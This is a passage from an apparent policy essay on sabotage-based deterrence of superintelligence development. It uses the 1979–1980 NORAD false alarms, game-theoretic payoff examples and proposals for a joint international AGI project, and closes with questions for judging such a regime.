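Deterrence by sabotage keeps rivals ready to attack each other, so a technical fault could start a conflict that neither side wanted. Nuclear deterrence has come close to such accidents. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed a mass raid after test data simulating a missile attack entered the live warning system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

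The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how ten fighters took off during the false alert, along with the plane from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that six minutes later, satellite data failed to confirm an attack, and leaders decided not to retaliate. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

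More false alarms followed in June 1980, when a faulty circuit made displays show missiles that did not exist. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because officers quickly recognised the error. But the system often relied on such human judgment. The senators found that officers had met 78 times in 1979 and 69 times in the first half of 1980 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have ended worse during a political crisis.

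American officers could check satellite data against radar within minutes. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building superintelligence has no similar check, though it may have weeks rather than minutes to decide.

This danger may not affect the equilibrium. Suppose a standoff carries a 1% annual chance of an accidental war in which each country would lose 100, whether or not it restrains itself. The risk is the same whichever choice a country makes, so restraint remains a best response. After 11 years, however, the chance that a war has happened is about 10.5%, and the expected loss exceeds the 10 that each country gained from restraint in the original example. A standoff may therefore stop being worth having if it lasts too long.

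### When the best outcome is not an equilibrium

The opposite problem arises when everybody would prefer restraint but somebody would gain by breaking it. In the original two-government example, each country gets 10 more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing, but without a price neither will restrain itself. To make restraint stable, somebody has to change the payoffs, what the players know, or who the players are.

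Penalties and prize-sharing both change the payoffs, but some helpful changes make restraint harder to sustain. For example, if Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy halved the catastrophe cost from 10 to 5, mutual racing would become less harmful, but the price needed for mutual restraint would rise from 6 to 11.

Better information could lead governments to hold back without a penalty. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. Gradual progress would let governments see the danger in existing systems, whereas sceptics assume it will remain abstract. In the example, neither government needs a penalty to hold back once both put the catastrophe cost above 16 and trust each other. But Ord also expects that a sudden acceleration could put the first lab many years ahead,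 increasing the pressure to race. New evidence could also show that the danger is smaller than governments feared.

Replacing two rival projects with one joint project can remove the contest. If the United States and China built AGI together and shared the 120 equally, each would get 60. Each might still gain by running a secret project on the side, so they would need inspections. Abraham and colleagues describe proposals for an international consortium that would have real-time access to the most advanced models. If other countries had seats, it would also represent people whom a bargain between two governments leaves out. But a joint project would give a few people enormous power, and no competitor could take over if the people running it became careless.

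Before supporting a regime that passes the equilibrium test, one should ask:

1. Would the players be better off without it, once their payoffs include the benefits of earlier AI?
2. Who would bear its costs without having any say in it, and how much weight do future generations get?
3. If the fine is meant to equal the harm, who estimates the harm, and what happens if the estimate is ten times too low?
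4. How much lawful research would people abandon for fear of a mistaken conviction?
5. What could the enforcers do with their information and power, and who could remove them?
6. What evidence would justify relaxing the limit, and could a government propose that without being punished?
7. How likely is the regime to cause a war by accident in an average year, and how many years does it have to last?
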